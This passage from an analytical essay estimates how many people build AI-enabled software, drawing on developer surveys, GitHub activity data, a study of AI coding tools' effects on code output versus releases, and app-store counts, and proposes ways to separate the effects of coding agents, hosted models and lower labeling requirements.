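The ratios differ so much mainly because each defines a specialist differently. They were also rough guesses by people who stood to gain from a large market. But the argument holds even at the lowest ratio. If one software engineer in 60 started building with AI, there would be as many of these new builders as machine-learning engineers in Replicate's estimate.

These are estimates of how many people could build AI-enabled products, but far fewer were doing so at the time. Wang noted in his essay that the job site Indeed had ten times as many openings for machine-learning engineers as for AI engineers, his name for programmers who build on existing models. He predicted that the ratio would reverse within five years.

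### Estimates for the four kinds of builder

Nobody knows exactly how many people write software. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* estimates from surveys that 48.4 million did in the third quarter of 2025, including amateurs. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* gives SlashData's estimate for professionals alone as 36.5 million at the start of that year, while JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* estimates 20.8 million for 2025. Since 2022, the number of professionals has risen by about two-thirds on SlashData's estimates and by a fifth on JetBrains'.

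Bilic Arar reports that the number of amateur programmers fell by more than a million in the year to early 2025. That is surprising if AI was drawing beginners into programming. However, some amateurs may have become professionals, and the first widely used coding agent appeared only in February 2025.

The closest available figure for the number of model adapters is the 100,000 to 500,000 people who work as machine-learning engineers, but many of them may never fine-tune a model, and some people who fine-tune models have other job titles. Counting the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would not give a reliable number either, because one person can upload dozens of versions of the same model and companies often don't share models trained on private data.

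GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), an annual report on the site's activity, found 1.1 million public projects that used an LLM SDK, a package of ready-made code for connecting software to a language model. This is a more direct figure for application developers, but the number of people could be higher or lower because some developers have several such projects and others work only in private.

Builders who aren't programmers are the hardest to count. Microsoft said in July 2026 that 50 million people used its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot (Office 365 IT Pros, *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*, 2026). But that figure includes professional programmers and leaves out people who use other companies' tools.

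| Kind of builder | Closest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 5,000 (2023) | Researchers of large language models, as estimated in Latent Space |
| Model adapters | 100,000 to 500,000 (2023) | People in machine-learning jobs, from AI Engineer and Replicate |
| Application developers | 1.1 million (2025) | Public projects that use an LLM SDK, from GitHub |
| Non-programmer builders | No direct count | The 50 million Copilot users reported by Office 365 IT Pros include professionals |

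Only the count of application developers includes an earlier year for comparison, so the other counts can't show whether the number of builders has grown.

### Accounts, people and builders

GitHub's user numbers seem to show much faster growth than SlashData's estimate of the world's developers. GitHub had 100 million users in early 2023, 180 million in September 2025 and more than 225 million by July 2026, according to 极客公园's *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* (2026) ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub"). GitHub said in its 2025 report that more than 36 million developers had joined in a year. SlashData's estimate rose by little more than a million between the start of 2025 and the third quarter.

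GitHub counted 28 million developers in the United States in 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 1.71 million people employed there as software developers, or about one for every 16 GitHub accounts. Students, hobbyists and people in related jobs explain some of the difference, but people can also have several accounts and seldom close old ones.

Many people also open an account for reasons other than building software. According to the Chinese article, one of the site's recent successes is a guide to living longer and wasting less money, which is closer to an e-book than a program. More than 27,000 users bookmarked it in under a month. Others may join to get an AI assistant. GitHub links a jump in sign-ups to the launch of a free version of Copilot in December 2024, and nearly 80% of new users try Copilot within a week. Some of them will later build something, but the sign-up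 figures don't measure how many.

Counts of activity are even less useful for estimating the number of people, because one person can now run many agents at once. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), developers sent new code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in the latest report year, more than in the previous two years combined. Agents opened more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

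These percentages are probably too low, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. If 110 million pull requests were 40% of September's total, about 165 million had no detected agent. The same calculation for March, when agents opened about a sixth as many, gives around 90 million. People are unlikely to have nearly doubled their output in six months, so undetected agents probably wrote many of September's 165 million.

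Comparing one year's report with the next can also be misleading. GitHub's 2025 report gives nearly 1 billion commits for that year, while the 2026 report gives 12.9 billion for roughly the same period, presumably because the later report includes private projects. Counts of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted, seem comparable. They rose from about 403 million in 2024 to 519 million in 2025 and 1.3 billion in 2026.

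### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of this activity ends in finished software. They studied three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and edit whole files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, can complete a task on their own and submit a finished pull request.

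The researchers used traces in public projects, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads, to tell when people started using some tools. For others, they used confidential records from Microsoft. They could not rely on a simple before-and-after comparison because people often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. Such a comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work that people would have done anyway.

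To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Choosing the match from the previous year made it less likely that this person was secretly using AI too. For each pair, they calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{adopter's weekly output}}{\text{adopter's earlier average}} - \frac{\text{match's weekly output}}{\text{match's earlier average}}$$

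and averaged the results. If an adopter goes from two commits a week to five while the match goes from 2 to 2.4, the effect is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, or 130%.

The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a version of the software that a developer has packaged for other people to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
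| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Adopting all three generations of AI tools raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. To check whether developers had adopted the tools during periods when they were already busy, the researchers applied the same method to two tools that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, raised commits by 23%, far less than the AI agents did. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the rise in commits, although the study was not a randomised experiment. In a randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues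 cite, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower.

The totals are approximate because they add together effects measured on different groups of developers, and the total for releases leaves out autonomous agents. The gain in releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who used GitHub's supervised agent or Codex.

The averages also overstate the growth in total output, because they give a developer who makes one commit a month as much weight as one who makes a hundred. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217%, and the most active quarter by 62%. But the least active quarter had averaged only 0.4 commits a week, so they gained less than one a week, compared with about 13 for the most active quarter.

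### Why more code leads to so few releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software production as a series of stages. At each stage, someone has to add work to the output of the previous one, such as checking whether the code is correct or deciding whether it is ready for users. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, unfinished work accumulates at the later stages.

How badly code piles up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human checking and judgement.

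In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor of *G*, then output at the next stage grows by

$$G_{\text{next}} = \left(0.75\,G^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The formula's exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25, and its weight of 0.75 measures how much each stage depends on the previous stage's output. Autocomplete increased lines of code by a factor of 3.28. With that input, the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files and, when repeated for each later stage, 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51 for files and 1.10 for releases.

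By the same formula, an unlimited amount of free code would increase releases by less than 10%, hardly more than autocomplete already has. Agents have increased releases by 20%, more than this limit, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete alone and consider it suggestive, but it explains why a further improvement in writing code might matter much less than a small improvement in reviewing it.

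The estimates are also getting old. They cover people who adopted the tools by December 2025, and the effect was still growing. Among the earliest Claude Code users, it rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. As agents take over more of the checking, the gap between code written and software released could shrink.

### Why the study can't show whether newcomers arrived

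The study leaves out newcomers, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether more people can build software. Demirer and colleagues noticed that people had created many projects, and even accounts, only to try out a coding tool, so they required everyone in the sample to have made commits at least 11 weeks before adopting one. They also excluded Replit and Lovable, two services aimed mainly at people who don't program.

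The rule for releases was stricter. Because the researchers divided each developer's output by that developer's earlier average, they had to drop anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of the about 17,300 Claude Code users in the sample. Someone whose first release was an app made with Claude Code's help would not count towards the 30%.

The least active developers made the largest percentage gains, which suggests that people with little programming experience benefit the most. If so, newcomers might benefit even more. But low activity on GitHub is an unreliable sign of inexperience, because some of these developers may be experts who work mostly in private.

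### New apps and their users

Because app stores include newcomers' work, Demirer and colleagues also counted the new apps that appeared each month in four software marketplaces, excluding apps from the largest technology companies.

New releases rose most clearly on Apple's App Store, which gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000, half the 2020 level. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

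However, people did not use new software more. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, even where the number of apps had doubled. A growing share of apps also had almost no users. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

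Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users in meaningful numbers. That is right for the typical new app, but the number of apps with a small audience has probably grown. Suppose that Apple's store gained 40,000 apps a month before the increase, 21% of which got at least ten ratings, and that it now gains 100,000, of which 14% do. The number of new apps with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 14,000 a month. These apps would share roughly the same total number of ratings as before, so their audiences would be smaller on average, but even a few dozen users is a real change for someone who has never published an app before.

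The total may have stayed flat for several reasons. Many of the new apps may be bad because their makers did the easy part and skipped the testing and polishing. Or the apps may be as good as older ones but compete for the same limited attention. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right. They also had barely a year of data from the period of coding agents, and a good app can take longer than three months to become known.

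The number of apps also doesn't show how many people built them. One person with a coding agent could publish twenty apps in a month, which would look the same in these data as twenty people each publishing their first. A count of first-time publishers would be much more useful, especially if it also recorded how many were still updating their app a year later.

### Software that appears in no store

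One reply to the finding about flat use is that much of the new software was never meant for a store. A shop owner might ask a coding agent for a program that sorts complaints in one inbox. The program would have no ratings or downloads, but it could save its only user an hour a day. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit software that companies write for internal use.

GitHub's figures give this reply some support. In 2025, 81.5% of contributions went to private projects, and the number of private projects grew by 33%, compared with 19% for public ones. But GitHub attributes this mainly to organisations, so the figures may reflect companies more than shop owners. People who use a tool that hides the code might also never open a GitHub account.

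The reply could well be right, but it is hard to test because downloads would be flat whether millions of people were making useful tools for themselves or making things they abandoned after a week. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults, not just people who already work in technology, whether they have created software by describing what they wanted, and whether they were still using it three months later.

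Software can also meet a lower standard if only one person uses it. If the shop owner's program misses a complaint, the owner bears the consequences. Once other people use an app, its maker is also responsible for their data. A non-programmer can see whether a booking form works, but may not realise that strangers can read the bookings. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only by ratings and downloads, which wouldn't reveal such a flaw either.

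Code review is the usual protection against flaws, and agents make more work for reviewers. Rojas reports that 87% of the pull requests agents start change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. Rojas also warns that the speed of agents has given attackers more openings, but does not count the flaws in apps that agents write. A company can pay an engineer to look for such flaws, but someone working alone would have to rely on another AI system, which may miss the same problems.

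### Separating the possible causes

Even a perfect count of builders would not show whether they started building because data requirements fell. During the same period, companies also began selling access to models hosted on their own computers, and coding agents appeared. By 2026, someone starting a first project could benefit from all three at once.

The three developments help different people. Needing fewer labels mostly helps model adapters, and application developers whose product depends on a distinction specific to their company. Hosted models help application developers in general, who no longer have to know how to run a model. Coding agents help non-programmers most, because they remove the need to write code. They also let programmers produce more and can do some of a model adapter's work. None of the three is likely to have added many model developers.

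The timing suggests that coding agents are the main cause of the recent rise in new apps. Label requirements fell sharply between 2018 and 2023, and hosted models spread in 2023 and 2024. But the number of new iPhone apps showed no clear increase from 2023 to early 2025, and the number of new Android apps had been falling for most of the time since 2020. Both began to rise in 2025, when coding agents arrived. Chrome extensions are a partial exception, because their growth began in 2024. They are simple enough that autocomplete alone may have helped.

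This evidence concerns all apps, however, and most apps contain no model. If AI-enabled products rose from 1% of new apps to 5% while everything else declined slightly, the total would hardly change. A better test is to compare the growth of apps that contain a model with the growth of apps that don't:

$$\text{relative growth} = \frac{\text{apps with a model, now} \,/\, \text{apps with a model, before}}{\text{other apps, now} \,/\, \text{other apps, before}}$$

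Coding agents should help with both kinds of app, so their effect should largely cancel out. Any remaining difference would come from changes that affect only AI-enabled products, such as hosted models and lower data requirements.

GitHub's 2025 report counted 1.1 million public projects that used an LLM SDK, of which about 694,000 were less than a year old. The total had therefore grown from about 400,000 in a year, a factor of 2.7, while all public projects grew by a factor of 1.2. By this rough comparison, the growth factor for projects using an LLM SDK was about 2.3 times that for all public projects, which suggests that something other than coding agents was attracting people to AI-enabled products.

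In the same figures, public projects increased by at least 65 million that year, and those using an LLM SDK made up only about 1% of the increase. Some of the others will have used a model in a way that GitHub didn't detect, but most didn't use one, so falling data requirements can't explain the overall growth.

Relative growth has other possible causes. Language models were fashionable, investors wanted to fund products that used them, and customers were asking for them. Demirer and colleagues raise the same concern about the app stores, where some new apps may exist only to meet demand for AI. Rapid growth is also easier from a small base. And coding agents may be better at writing code that calls a language model than at writing other software, such as games, in which case their effect would not cancel out of the comparison.

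Builders usually get hosted models and lower labeling requirements at the same time, so another comparison is needed to separate their effects. Companies could rent ready-made classifiers for some tasks, such as detecting spam, long before they could prompt a language model, but for others, such as sorting messages into a company's own categories, they had to collect labels themselves. If data requirements were the main obstacle, the number of products for tasks that required custom labels should have grown much faster since 2020 than the number for tasks with ready-made classifiers. If both grew at similar rates, the convenience of renting a general model, or enthusiasm for AI, would be a likelier explanation.

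A researcher could run a similar test on factories that have programmers but few photographs of defects, like Ng's phone maker, because coding agents alone would not help them much. The test would check whether factories with rare defects adopted automatic inspection faster than factories with common defects after pretrained vision models improved. Inspection systems don't appear in app stores or public GitHub projects, so the researcher would have to ask the factories.
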